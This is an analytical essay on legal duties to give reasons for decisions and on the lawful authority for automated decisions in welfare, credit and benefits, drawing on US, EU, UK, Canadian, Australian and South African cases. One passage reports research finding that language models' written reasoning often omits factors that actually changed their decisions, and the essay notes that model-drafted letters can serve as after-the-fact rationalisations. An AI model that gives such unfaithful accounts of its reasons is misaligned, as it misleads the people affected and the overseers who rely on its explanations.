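Suppose the agency finally tells the claimant that it stopped her payment because £900 she had not declared arrived in her account in March. Her lawyer will want to know whether that was the agency's actual reason, which is a question of explanation, and whether the law allows an agency to stop a payment for that reason, which is a question of justification. A statement of reasons, the written grounds that many laws require a decision-maker to give, has to contain the actual reason, and that reason has to be one the law allows.

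The letter can fail to give the official's real ground, or it can give one that is not lawful. If the official stopped the benefit to meet his monthly target, a letter that cites the deposit does not give his real ground. If the letter truthfully cites her postcode, it gives the real ground, but the law does not allow an agency to stop a benefit for that reason. An agency can also give no reasons at all. Lawyers generally treat that as a separate defect from a wrong decision, because the agency may have had good reasons and not stated them.

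### Chenery and Regents

The American rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought preferred shares in it while reorganising it. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange these for shares in the new company, as other shareholders could, because it thought that court-made rules about trustees required this. The Supreme Court held that the rules did not require it. The Commission's lawyers also defended the refusal with a different argument, based on the Commission's experience of reorganisations, but the Court would not consider a ground on which the Commission had not acted, and sent the case back. The Commission reached the same result on the new ground, and in 1947 the Court upheld that decision.

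The law had therefore allowed this outcome all along. But Congress had given the choice to the Commission, so a court that supplied the missing ground would have been making the Commission's decision for it.

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) applied the rule to reasons an agency added after its decision. In 2017 the department ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Its acting head gave a short explanation, relying on the attorney general's opinion that the programme was unlawful. After a lower court found this inadequate, her successor wrote a second memorandum with additional policy reasons. The Supreme Court disregarded the new reasons. As Brandes summarises the rule, an agency may later elaborate on the reasons it gave but may not provide new ones. To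 rely on new reasons, it must make a new decision.

The first memorandum failed because the department had not considered ending the programme's benefits while keeping the protection from deportation, or how far people had come to rely on the programme. All parties agreed that the department could end DACA if it did so properly. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting in part, thought the rule should only stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court, and so should not exclude the second memorandum, which came from the head of the department. Sending the case back takes time, but if later memoranda counted, an agency could decide first and look for reasons once somebody sued, and the people suing would face what the majority called a moving target.

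In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government had given its reason in time, but the reason appeared to be false. The commerce secretary said that asking about citizenship in the 2020 census would help to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court accepted that he could lawfully include such a question. However, the evidence showed that he had wanted it from the start and had looked for a department to request it, so the Court found the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back. Such findings are rare. American courts normally accept an agency's stated reasons unless there is strong evidence of bad faith, so a careful official can often give a false reason without a court rejecting it.

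### The European Union, Canada and England

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the duty to give reasons part of a right to good administration. Article 41 is addressed to the EU's own institutions, so a claimant dealing with a national welfare agency will mostly depend on national law.

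The EU's Court of Justice requires an institution's statement of reasons to disclose its reasoning clearly and unequivocally, so that people can decide whether to challenge a measure and the court can review it. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), the Court held that missing or inadequate reasons breach an essential procedural requirement, and that EU judges must raise the breach even if nobody complains of it. The Court criticised the lower court for confusing this requirement with the question of whether the reasons are correct, which concerns the substance of the decision. An institution can therefore lose for failing to disclose its reasons adequately, even if they were good, and can still lose on the substance if it disclosed them clearly.

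Canada's Supreme Court combined the two demands in *Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. People born in Canada are normally citizens, but the law makes an exception for the children of diplomats and other employees of foreign governments, and the registrar of citizenship used it to cancel his certificate. The Court held that a reasonable decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible. Where the law requires reasons, the outcome must be justifiable, and the decision-maker must also use those reasons to justify it to the person it affects. The registrar's reasons failed this test because they did not address strong evidence, in the statute and in international law, that the exception covered only people with diplomatic immunity.

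Canadian courts treat a failure to give required reasons as a breach of fair procedure, and bad reasons as making the decision itself unreasonable. They usually send an unreasonable decision back to the decision-maker, even if a better argument might have supported it. In Vavilov's case the Court saw no point in doing so because it thought the only possible answer was that he was a citizen.

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons. The House of Lords said so in *Doody* (1993), but found that fairness required the Home Secretary to give reasons to prisoners serving life sentences when he fixed the minimum time they would serve. Many statutes also create such a duty, and a benefit claimant can usually ask for written reasons for a decision she can appeal. Australian legislation also specifies what written reasons must contain where an Act requires them. Brandes notes that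 they must set out the findings on material facts and refer to the evidence. Under a similar rule, the agency would have to state in its letter that it had found the £900 to be undeclared income and what it had based that finding on.

Where English law imposes no duty to give reasons, failing to give them does not make a decision defective, and the claimant has to show that the decision was unlawful without knowing its grounds. However, in *Lonrho* (1989), the House of Lords said that if the known facts point overwhelmingly towards a different decision, a court may infer from a minister's silence that he had no rational reason for his decision.

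English courts also distrust reasons given after the decision. In *Ermakov* (1995), a council gave one ground in its letter for finding a family intentionally homeless, and its official gave another in a later witness statement. The Court of Appeal refused to let the second replace the first. But winning did not entitle the family, or the managers in *Chenery*, to a different result. A claimant who wins because her decision letter was inadequate may soon receive a better-reasoned letter stopping the same payment.

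### How and why in the rules on automated decisions

These doctrines were made for public bodies and mostly don't apply to banks and phone companies. Legislatures have written other rules for automated decisions, which often cover private firms too. Brandes reports that Cobbe distinguishes explaining how a decision was made from giving the reasons why. Explaining how means identifying the data and procedure that produced the result, while explaining why means giving the grounds for the decision and, in a full answer, showing what makes them good enough.

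**The GDPR.** In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the proceedings as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score indicating very good credit, which did not explain the refusal.

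In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives the person affected a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. If the score behind a refusal differed from the score the person was given, the company must explain the difference. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. A counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, may be enough.

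The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), accurately describes this as a right to know how the decision was taken. Suppose Dun & Bradstreet truthfully told CK that she would have passed with an address in another district. She would have her explanation, but the company would not have shown that her district was a good reason to refuse her. The explanation would mainly help her contest the decision, which the Court regards as the purpose of explaining it.

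She would still find it hard to check whether the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she would need the formula, the values it assigned to her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. Little of that is concise or intelligible. A company that considers such material a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. In practice, the authority or court may have to check the explanation for her.

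Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including decisions that an official takes. A person can ask for an explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system's role is part of how the decision was made. The Article does not define the "main elements", but if they include the grounds for the decision, the explanation would also cover why it was made.

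The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to grant or revoke benefits, so Article 86 could help a claimant whose payment an official stopped after reading a system's flag. It is less clear when she can start using it. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so a claimant could argue that she can already use it. But since the article covers only high-risk systems, December 2027 seems the safer date.

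**American credit notices.** Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle an applicant to the specific principal reasons, so a lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender must disclose the factors it actually scored but need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. If the age of her car was a reason, the notice must say so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

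The lender still has to identify the principal factors, and the commentary allows more than one method. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed, and another uses the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for credit history. People who just passed average 30 and 20, so under the first method her principal factor is income, where she is 10 points short. All applicants average 24 and 26, so under the second it is credit history, where she is 11 points short. Both notices would be true, but she would learn different things from them about what to improve.

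Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, replaced the state's earlier AI law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when an automated system materially influences a decision about something such as a job, a home, a loan or insurance. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has thirty days to describe the decision and the system's role in it in plain language. The person can then ask for further details, such as the system's name and version and the types of personal data it used. The statute's wording apparently allows an employer to tell a rejected applicant that an automated score counted for half of its decision without telling her what lowered the score.

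The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would have added the principal reasons for the outcome to the notice. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026), an organisation unable to explain those reasons accurately would not have complied. Mondaq's *Revised Draft Rules For The Colorado ADMT Act And Conversational AI Act* (2026) reports that an October draft changed the contents of the notice, so the August wording may not match the rules that the department adopted on 19 November. Enforcement may also be delayed because the AI company xAI has challenged the Act in court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion.

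The Act would do little for the benefit claimant in any case. It mentions public benefits but excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) also notes the department's position that the Act does not apply to state and local governments. The Act protects trade secrets more than EU law does, because a Colorado company may withhold one as long as it tells the person that it is withholding something.

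| Rule | How? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional duty to give reasons | Only as far as the grounds reveal it | Yes: the grounds relied on, which must support the decision in law |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes: the procedure and principles actually applied | Only which data led to the result, not why they should count |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes: the system's role | Possibly, if the "main elements" include the grounds |
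| US credit notices | No | In part: the principal factors, without any defence of them |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes: the system's role | Not in the statute, though the August draft rules required the principal reasons |

### Rights to a legal justification

None of the four newer rules clearly entitles a person to reasons that support the decision in law. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that courts should nevertheless interpret the European rights as requiring such reasons, and he uses credit scoring as his example. He says that explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP serve the needs of developers, while consumers need knowledge they can act on, which they don't get from a list of weights or from being told only that a bank used AI. He calls compliance of this kind a "regulatory fiction". In earlier research by Górski and his colleagues, even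 lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of such methods, which looked nothing like the facts and arguments they were used to.

Górski relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which someone reaches a conclusion, and the context of justification, in which she defends it. However a judge reached her conclusion, she has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them. A Polish court that relies on an expert cannot simply say that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank that relies on a credit agency's score.

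He finds some support in the texts. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, entitles borrowers to an explanation of the logic of automated processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. Under EU guidelines on the GDPR, companies should explain why the categories of data they use are relevant. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority has already required a justification for an automated decision.

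On the narrowest reading, the GDPR only requires companies to tell people that automated decision-making takes place and to describe it in general terms. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required a little more, but accepted the weights a system uses across all cases without an explanation of the individual one. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* makes these readings hard to maintain because it entitles CK to an explanation of her own result. It also supports Górski's complaint about formulas. But the right to know which principles a company applied does not oblige the company to apply good ones.

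Górski's proposal also has a weakness that the older law avoids. If justification is separate from discovery, a bank could offer a lawful and persuasive ground that played no part in its refusal. The Court in *Chenery* would have rejected such a ground however good it was. A right to legal justification would therefore need to require, as the duty to give reasons does, that the stated grounds be the real ones. For an automated score, that requires some of the technical explanation Górski wants to move beyond.

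A law must also specify which reasons are good enough. Benefit law does this in detail. The Consumer Credit Directive does it to some extent, by limiting the assessment of a borrower to relevant and accurate information about her income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A bank would struggle to justify marking her down for her friends on social media. But a phone company is mostly free to choose its customers as long as it does not discriminate unlawfully. Its legal justification for refusing CK could be as short as "we don't accept customers with low scores", and she would learn more from an explanation of the score.

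### Reasons drafted by a language model

Górski thinks language models could write these justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. A welfare agency could produce its letters the same way. Whether the reasons were the official's own would then depend more on whether he had decided on those grounds than on who chose the words.

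Courts faced a similar question before language models, when judges copied from lawyers' submissions. In *Cojocaru* (2013), the trial judge had taken 321 of the 368 paragraphs of his judgment almost word for word from one side's submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada did not set the judgment aside for that reason. It presumed that the judge had done his job, and asked whether the copying would convince a reasonable person that he had not put his mind to the issues.

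The first cases about AI support a similar view. In *Evans v HMRC* (2025), a British tax tribunal judge disclosed that he had used an AI tool to summarise documents. He said that he had treated the summaries as a first draft and checked them, and that he had evaluated the arguments entirely himself. He was describing his own practice, not ruling that it was lawful. In October 2025, an appeal court in Esquel, Argentina, annulled a criminal conviction because the written judgment still contained a sentence offering a passage ready to copy and paste. The court was not satisfied that the reasoning was the judge's own, and it ordered a new trial.

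If an official reads the claimant's bank records, concludes that the £900 was wages, asks a model to put this politely and checks the letter, he has given his own reasons. If he stops the payment because of the flag and then asks the model for grounds, the letter is an after-the-fact rationalisation, even if he agrees with every word of it. The case is harder when he receives a recommendation and a draft letter together. He may read the evidence and be persuaded by the draft, in which case its reasons can become his own. But he may also sign because the draft sounds right, and the letter would be the same either way.

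If the model itself makes the decision, its letter is even less reliable as a statement of reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models' written reasoning often left out characteristics that had changed their decisions. A letter with such an omission fails the first demand on any statement of reasons. Górski's layer of rules could catch a misquoted regulation, but not an influence that the model never mentioned.

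Rules about automated decisions may not address the problem. Colorado's Act, for instance, excludes tools that an individual uses solely to draft or summarise information for human review, and this exclusion may well cover a model that writes an official's letters. Cobbe suggests, in Brandes's summary, that the law may need a way for officials to show that they did not simply adopt a system's output. An agency could provide one fairly easily by requiring the official to enter his grounds before the model shows him a draft. He could still copy them from the flag, but a court could at least compare his note with the letter.

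## When an automated decision is authorised

The claimant's lawyer asked who had the power to stop the payment, and the agency's letter doesn't answer that question. Even if the letter gives the official's real ground and the law allows that ground, the decision is unlawful if whoever made it had no power to do so. For example, a neighbour who could prove that the claimant had hidden a job would still have no power to stop her benefit.

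For an ordinary decision, the lawyer checks whether the law gives the agency this power and whether the official who used it had authority to act for the agency. If software stopped the payment, she also has to check whether the law lets a machine use the power.

### The body and the official

Public bodies mostly have only the powers that legislation gives them, under the conditions it sets. A statute might let an agency suspend a payment while it checks a claim, but end the benefit only after finding that the claimant is not entitled to it. If the agency ended the benefit just because software had flagged the claim, it would not have met the condition for using that power. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for calculating welfare debts automatically, had no legal basis for its method, and better software could not have made that method lawful.

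The power to decide a case also differs from the power to make a rule for every case. In *An Introduction to Automated Decision Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation*, Hofmann (2021) argues that software used under EU law works much like administrative rule-making, because it turns general legal duties into criteria for individual decisions. It therefore needs authorisation from the legislature, which must itself settle essential matters such as when an authority may limit a fundamental right. On this view, whoever set the agency's threshold at 0.6 made a rule for all its claimants. An official authorised to decide single claims may not have had the power to do that, and a contractor who set the number while installing the software almost certainly did not.

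Statutes often give a power to a minister, who will never see most of the cases. English law addresses this with a principle from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). The government had requisitioned a food company's factory during the war, and the company objected that an official, not the minister, had considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection. Lord Greene explained that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, so responsible officials perform them, and in law the official's decision is the minister's own. The minister therefore remains the decider, and has to answer to Parliament if he leaves an important matter to someone too junior. This differs in law from delegation, where the person who receives a power exercises it in his own right.

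The principle does not apply if the statute requires the minister to decide personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. A junior minister had signed the order detaining him, and the Court held, more than forty years later, that the order was invalid because the Secretary of State had to consider such a serious matter himself.

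It is doubtful whether *Carltona* covers a computer, because Lord Greene was describing responsible people. An official can notice that a case is unusual and refuse to sign, and the minister can ask him afterwards what he was thinking. A minister can, however, answer to Parliament for a program as well as for an official, and perhaps more easily, since the program will do the same thing every time. When Parliament wanted computers to decide British benefit claims, it enacted section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 rather than rely on *Carltona*. That section allows a computer to take the Secretary of State's decisions if one of his officers is responsible for its operation.

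### Whether a decision needs a mind

Without such a provision, a court may conclude that no decision exists, as happened in the 2018 Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*. Pintarich owed tax and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official entered details into a template, and the software produced a letter offering to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which the letter described as including interest. Pintarich paid. The tax office later told him that he still owed interest, because nobody had decided to waive it.

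The Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter looked like an outward expression, but no official had reached the conclusion it seemed to express.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that the legal concept of a decision had to change as agencies automated their work. He observed that complex decisions made without any human mental process were "rapidly becoming unexceptional" (Huggins, *Addressing Disconnection*). He also objected to letting an agency disown what it had issued in the form of a decision by pointing to what its staff had or had not been thinking.

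The majority's view has some appeal in this case, because if a clerk accidentally added a zero to a cheque, most people would say that the agency had made a mistake, not that it had decided to pay more. But the test makes the existence of a decision depend on a fact that only the agency can know. Pintarich had an official letter with a figure and a deadline, and could not have discovered that no thought lay behind it.

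The same test could help or harm the benefit claimant if it applied to her. When software stops her payment without anyone looking at her claim, nobody has reached a conclusion about her. She could argue that the agency therefore has no decision on which to withhold her money. But much of Australian judicial review is review of decisions, so the agency could reply that the court has nothing to review. It would be strange if the agency could avoid scrutiny because nobody had looked at her claim. Huggins worries that people will lose ways to challenge the government for this reason as it automates more.

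### Treating the computer's output as the official's decision

Legislatures can avoid the problem with a *deeming provision*, which requires courts to treat one thing as if it were another. Under section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs under her control to make decisions, and the law treats each decision as hers. The claimant knows whose decision to appeal against, and the department can't argue that no decision was made.

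A legislature can authorise an automated decision years after it was made, even though an agency in the position of the one in *Chenery* can't supply new reasons for a past decision. British taxpayers had argued in tribunals that automatically issued notices and penalties were invalid because no identifiable officer had decided to issue them. The Finance Act 2020 provided that HMRC may do by computer what one of its officers could do, and that for almost everyone this had always been the law.

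Deeming makes the head of the department the decision-maker in law, even if nobody considered where the claimant's £900 came from. Australian courts sometimes require an official to engage in an "active intellectual process" when a statute requires her to consider something, and Huggins lists as an open question whether an official who merely relies on a system has done so. Huggins also cites Will Bateman's point that required reasons must come from the person who exercised the power, not from a lawyer or a publicist. If that person is, in law, the head of the department, and she has never heard of the claimant, it is hard to see what reasons she could give.

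Deeming also doesn't help when the program applies the wrong law. A power to decide claims by computer is a power to apply the statute, and Huggins explains why programmers may misread it. Instructions in code have fixed meanings, and programmers prefer questions with yes-or-no answers, while statutes contain ambiguous terms whose meaning depends on context. Statutes also change. Between 2013 and 2017, the Australian parliament amended its main social security act about once a month on average, and one of its income tax acts every 3.4 weeks. Australian courts do not defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so an agency whose program contains a mistaken reading will act unlawfully in every case the mistake affects. But the courts won't rule on what a statute means until someone's rights are immediately at stake. The agency therefore can't ask a court to check its program in advance.

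### Laws that permit automation

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. When the decision rests on contract or consent, the person keeps rights that include human intervention.

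For a welfare agency, only authorisation by law is a realistic basis. The claimant has no contract with the agency, and she could hardly refuse consent if refusing meant losing her income. Under the Article, both the authorisation and the safeguards therefore depend on national law. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened this rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, but keeps stricter conditions for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

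**When a score is a decision.** An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by separating the scoring from the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan, and a lender decides whether to lend. A person known as OQ, who could not get a loan, asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that it just supplied scores, while others made the decisions.

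The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The Court of Justice was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender were treated as making a decision, because the applicant would have to ask the lender how the score was calculated, and the lender would not know.

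A score does not normally need authorising as a decision, but after *SCHUFA* this is true only while somebody really weighs it against other factors. If a lender nearly always follows the score, SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions to calculate it. The Court left the German court to decide whether a provision on scoring in German data protection law was adequate authorisation.

The ruling gives no percentage for "strongly", and it would be difficult to choose one because the same rate of agreement can have different causes. If officials agree with a fraud flag in 95% of cases, they may be deferring to it, or they may have checked the bank records each time and found that the flag was right.

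Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, as when an authority "may" grant an exemption. A margin of judgement is a power to apply a vague standard with only limited review by the courts, for example in marking an examination. If a rule requires the authority to charge a fixed fee for a certain licence, the authority has neither.

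This leaves people to decide what should happen to someone, but it still allows automated systems to decide difficult questions of fact. A law might require an agency to end a benefit whenever a claimant's earnings exceed a fixed amount, leaving it no discretion, yet her earnings may be very hard to establish. The fraud flag that was right only 27% of the time would have been an answer to a question of this kind.

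German benefit claims come under a separate provision, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which does not exclude discretion in the same words. It allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it requires the authority to take account of relevant facts the person has supplied that the automatic procedure would not pick up. That requirement would have helped the claimant who sold her furniture and the one whose nurse telephoned from the hospital. Of the rules compared here, it is best suited to the way welfare systems go wrong, though it does little for someone who doesn't know which facts to supply.

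In 2018, France's parliament passed a law that widened the administration's power to take individual decisions solely by algorithm. Opponents told the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, that the administration would give up its power to machines that made their own rules. The Council upheld the law that June, relying on several conditions. The decision must state that an algorithm was used, the person must be able to appeal, and the algorithm must not process sensitive data. The authority must also have enough control of the algorithm and its development to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to her. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

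Under the French ruling, an agency that cannot explain its algorithm has no power to let the algorithm decide alone. By contrast, breaching an ordinary duty to explain makes only one decision defective, and the agency can often remake it with a better explanation. A simple points system would easily meet the French condition. A large neural network might not, even if nobody at the agency had done anything wrong, because methods for explaining its outputs often do not accurately describe how it produced them.

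**Evaluative determinations.** Australia has moved towards permitting what section 35a excludes. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. A 2026 government bill to reform the scheme would have let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews, the bill's explanatory memorandum used this term for exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

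The last of these looks like an answer to *Pintarich*. Many statutes give an official a power once she is "satisfied" of something, which a computer never is. A legislature can tell courts to treat it as satisfied, but a court that would normally ask whether the official had reasonable grounds will then have to examine a program instead. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would automate decisions that ordinarily depend on human judgement, and that automated NDIS decisions would be harder for people to have reviewed.

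The bill has since become law. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*, the government introduced it on 14 May 2026, a Senate committee recommended on 14 August that Parliament pass it, and it passed on 19 August and received Royal Assent the next day. Both houses amended it before it passed. The department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) lists stronger safeguards for participants among the aims of the July amendments, and the government agreed to more changes in the Senate after feedback from disabled people and their families. iTnews described the bill before the Senate amended it, so the definition in the Act may be different.

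### When authority on paper fails

An agency can act unlawfully even when a legal provision expressly allows its automated checks, if that provision is invalid. In South Africa, the Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 who have little or no income. Regulations made by the responsible minister set an income limit of R624 a month and allowed the social security agency to test whether applicants were below it by checking government databases and verifying applicants' means with their banks.

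Buhle Sibya, whose testimony appears in Daily Maverick's *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (2026), was one of the people the banks' check excluded. She had received the grant since March 2021. In January 2023 the agency told her that she had additional income, but the only other money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial.

Two civil society organisations challenged the regulations, and in January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared the clauses authorising both checks unconstitutional and invalid. The judgment, Twala's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), records that both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. People could remain on the unemployment insurance or student aid database after their payments had stopped, and the agency did not ask why they were listed. The bank check counted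 every deposit as income, whatever it was for, even though some applicants share an account with relatives. Judge Twala held that "income" in the regulations meant money received regularly, so the check was not measuring income in that sense.

He also found that the state persisted with the bank check to reduce the number of people receiving the grant. The state had argued that a narrower meaning of income could raise the cost by up to R60 billion a year. But the purpose of the legislation was to support people who could not support themselves, and a minister with the power to make regulations for that purpose can't use it to exclude people who qualify.

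The main defect of the bank check, which the judgment calls "fully automated", was that it counted every deposit as income, not that it was automated. A clerk who read the bank statements the same way would have refused Sibya too. Automation did make the mistake easy to repeat. Applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence, and the state's own lawyers conceded that this made the appeal too narrow. The number of approved applicants fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. The checks cannot explain all of this fall, because new regulations that April also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 and allowed only online applications. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), in which the legal scholar Mark Gaffley discusses the case, treats it as a warning to monitor automated systems, not as a finding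 that they are inherently unlawful.

The ruling has not yet changed anything for applicants because the state's appeal suspended it. According to Daily Maverick, the agency has contracts with six banks to carry out means tests until July 2027. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. It had not ruled by late November. Until it does, it is uncertain whether the agency has the authority it has been using on millions of applications.

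### When authority stays hidden

A claimant can challenge a machine's authority to decide only if she knows that a machine was involved. In October 2025, Australia's Information Commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 federal agencies with legislative authority to automate decisions. All had published the general information that freedom of information law requires. According to Mondaq's summary, 17% of the agencies disclosed there that they used automated decision-making, 39% mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and 43% did not mention it. None had published a policy on it.

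Some of the 19 agencies that disclosed no automation may never have used it, since a statute that allows an agency to use a computer does not oblige it to. But a claimant can't tell which from the agencies' websites. According to the Commissioner, even the four agencies that disclosed their use of automation were unclear about how they used it. The Commissioner recommended that agencies list the decisions they automate, with examples. From 10 December 2026, amendments to Australia's privacy law also require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when a program makes, or substantially shapes, decisions that significantly affect people.

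Authority can also be hard to locate when a person is plainly involved. Since November 2025, human assessors in Australia's aged care system have visited older people and recorded their needs, and a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has then calculated their level of funding. iTnews reports that the assessors cannot override it. They only supply the data, though the people they visit will naturally think that the assessors made the decision. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a new assessment and received less support than before, and the department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill that would require such tools to support assessors' professional judgement and not replace it, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported.

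### Legal power and legitimacy

Suppose a valid statute lets the agency's computer stop payments, and the agency says so on its website. The claimant may accept this and still ask what gives anyone the right to treat her this way. She is asking about legitimacy, the moral entitlement to exercise power over others. Laws can confer legal power without legitimacy. For example, a dictator's decrees may be valid under a constitution he wrote himself.

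The philosopher A. John Simmons separates legitimacy from justification in his 1999 article *Justification and Legitimacy*. Justifying a state, in his sense, means showing that having one is better than having none, or that this kind of state is a good one. Showing that it is legitimate means showing that it has a right to rule particular people, which depends on its dealings with them. Similarly, a well-run business may deserve to exist, but that does not entitle it to bill someone who never became a customer. Simmons thinks only consent could give a state the right to rule. Since few people have really consented, he concludes that existing states are not legitimate, even if some of them do a lot of good.

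Simmons applies "justification" to institutions, whereas the claimant first asked whether good reasons supported one decision. His distinction applies to single decisions too. Even if the agency shows that its fraud system saves money and rarely makes mistakes, and that stopping her payment was right on the evidence, it has not shown that it was entitled to make that decision.

Joseph Raz ties the two more closely together. On his *service conception*, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), authorities exist to serve the people subject to them. Normally, a person has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following that person's directives than by judging for herself. A patient who wants to get well has such grounds for following her doctor's instructions. The directive then replaces her own weighing of the reasons, rather than being added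 to what she weighs.

Raz's theory seems to give an official grounds for treating the system's outputs as binding on questions of fraud if he would identify fraud more reliably by following them than by relying on his own judgement. The theory fits the claimant much less well, because the agency is taking her money away, not directing her to do something she already has reason to do. How well she could judge fraud is irrelevant. Raz later added that authority also requires that deciding the matter correctly be more important than deciding it for oneself, so even a very reliable system would not automatically acquire authority over people's lives.

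Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, think much of the literature on automated decisions has lost sight of this question. They first criticise researchers who treat legitimacy as a matter of what the public believes. This usage goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, and they find versions of it in work by danah boyd, by Ferreira, Merendino and Meadows, and by Waldman and Martin. Public belief is worth studying, since an agency that loses public support may have to change what it does, but the public can be wrong. Volkswagen and Enron had excellent reputations until people found out what they were doing. Stone and Mittelstadt think the public is especially likely to misjudge automated systems, because they seem objective, are often proprietary and become so much a part of daily life that people stop questioning them.

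Stone and Mittelstadt also criticise researchers who look for legitimacy in the quality of the decisions. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that inaccurate predictions undermine legitimacy, Waldman makes fairness a key requirement, and Calo and Citron think that agencies lose their claim to power when automation weakens their expertise and efficiency. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish who holds power from how it is exercised and what it is used for, and they argue that legitimacy is about who holds it. They give the example of someone who is far better with money than her impulsive friend. She would invest his savings wisely and with his interests at heart, but that doesn't entitle her to manage them.

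The example is convincing about friends, but public bodies are a harder case. If a legislature gave an agency power because of its expertise, as with the agencies Calo and Citron discuss, losing that expertise weakens the agency's claim to keep the power. Stone and Mittelstadt partly allow for this, since they accept that breaking the conditions on how a power is used can make its use illegitimate. Inaccuracy can therefore count against an agency's legitimacy, even though accuracy cannot create it. They also acknowledge that Wang and colleagues, whom they criticise, call accuracy, fairness and efficiency necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient.

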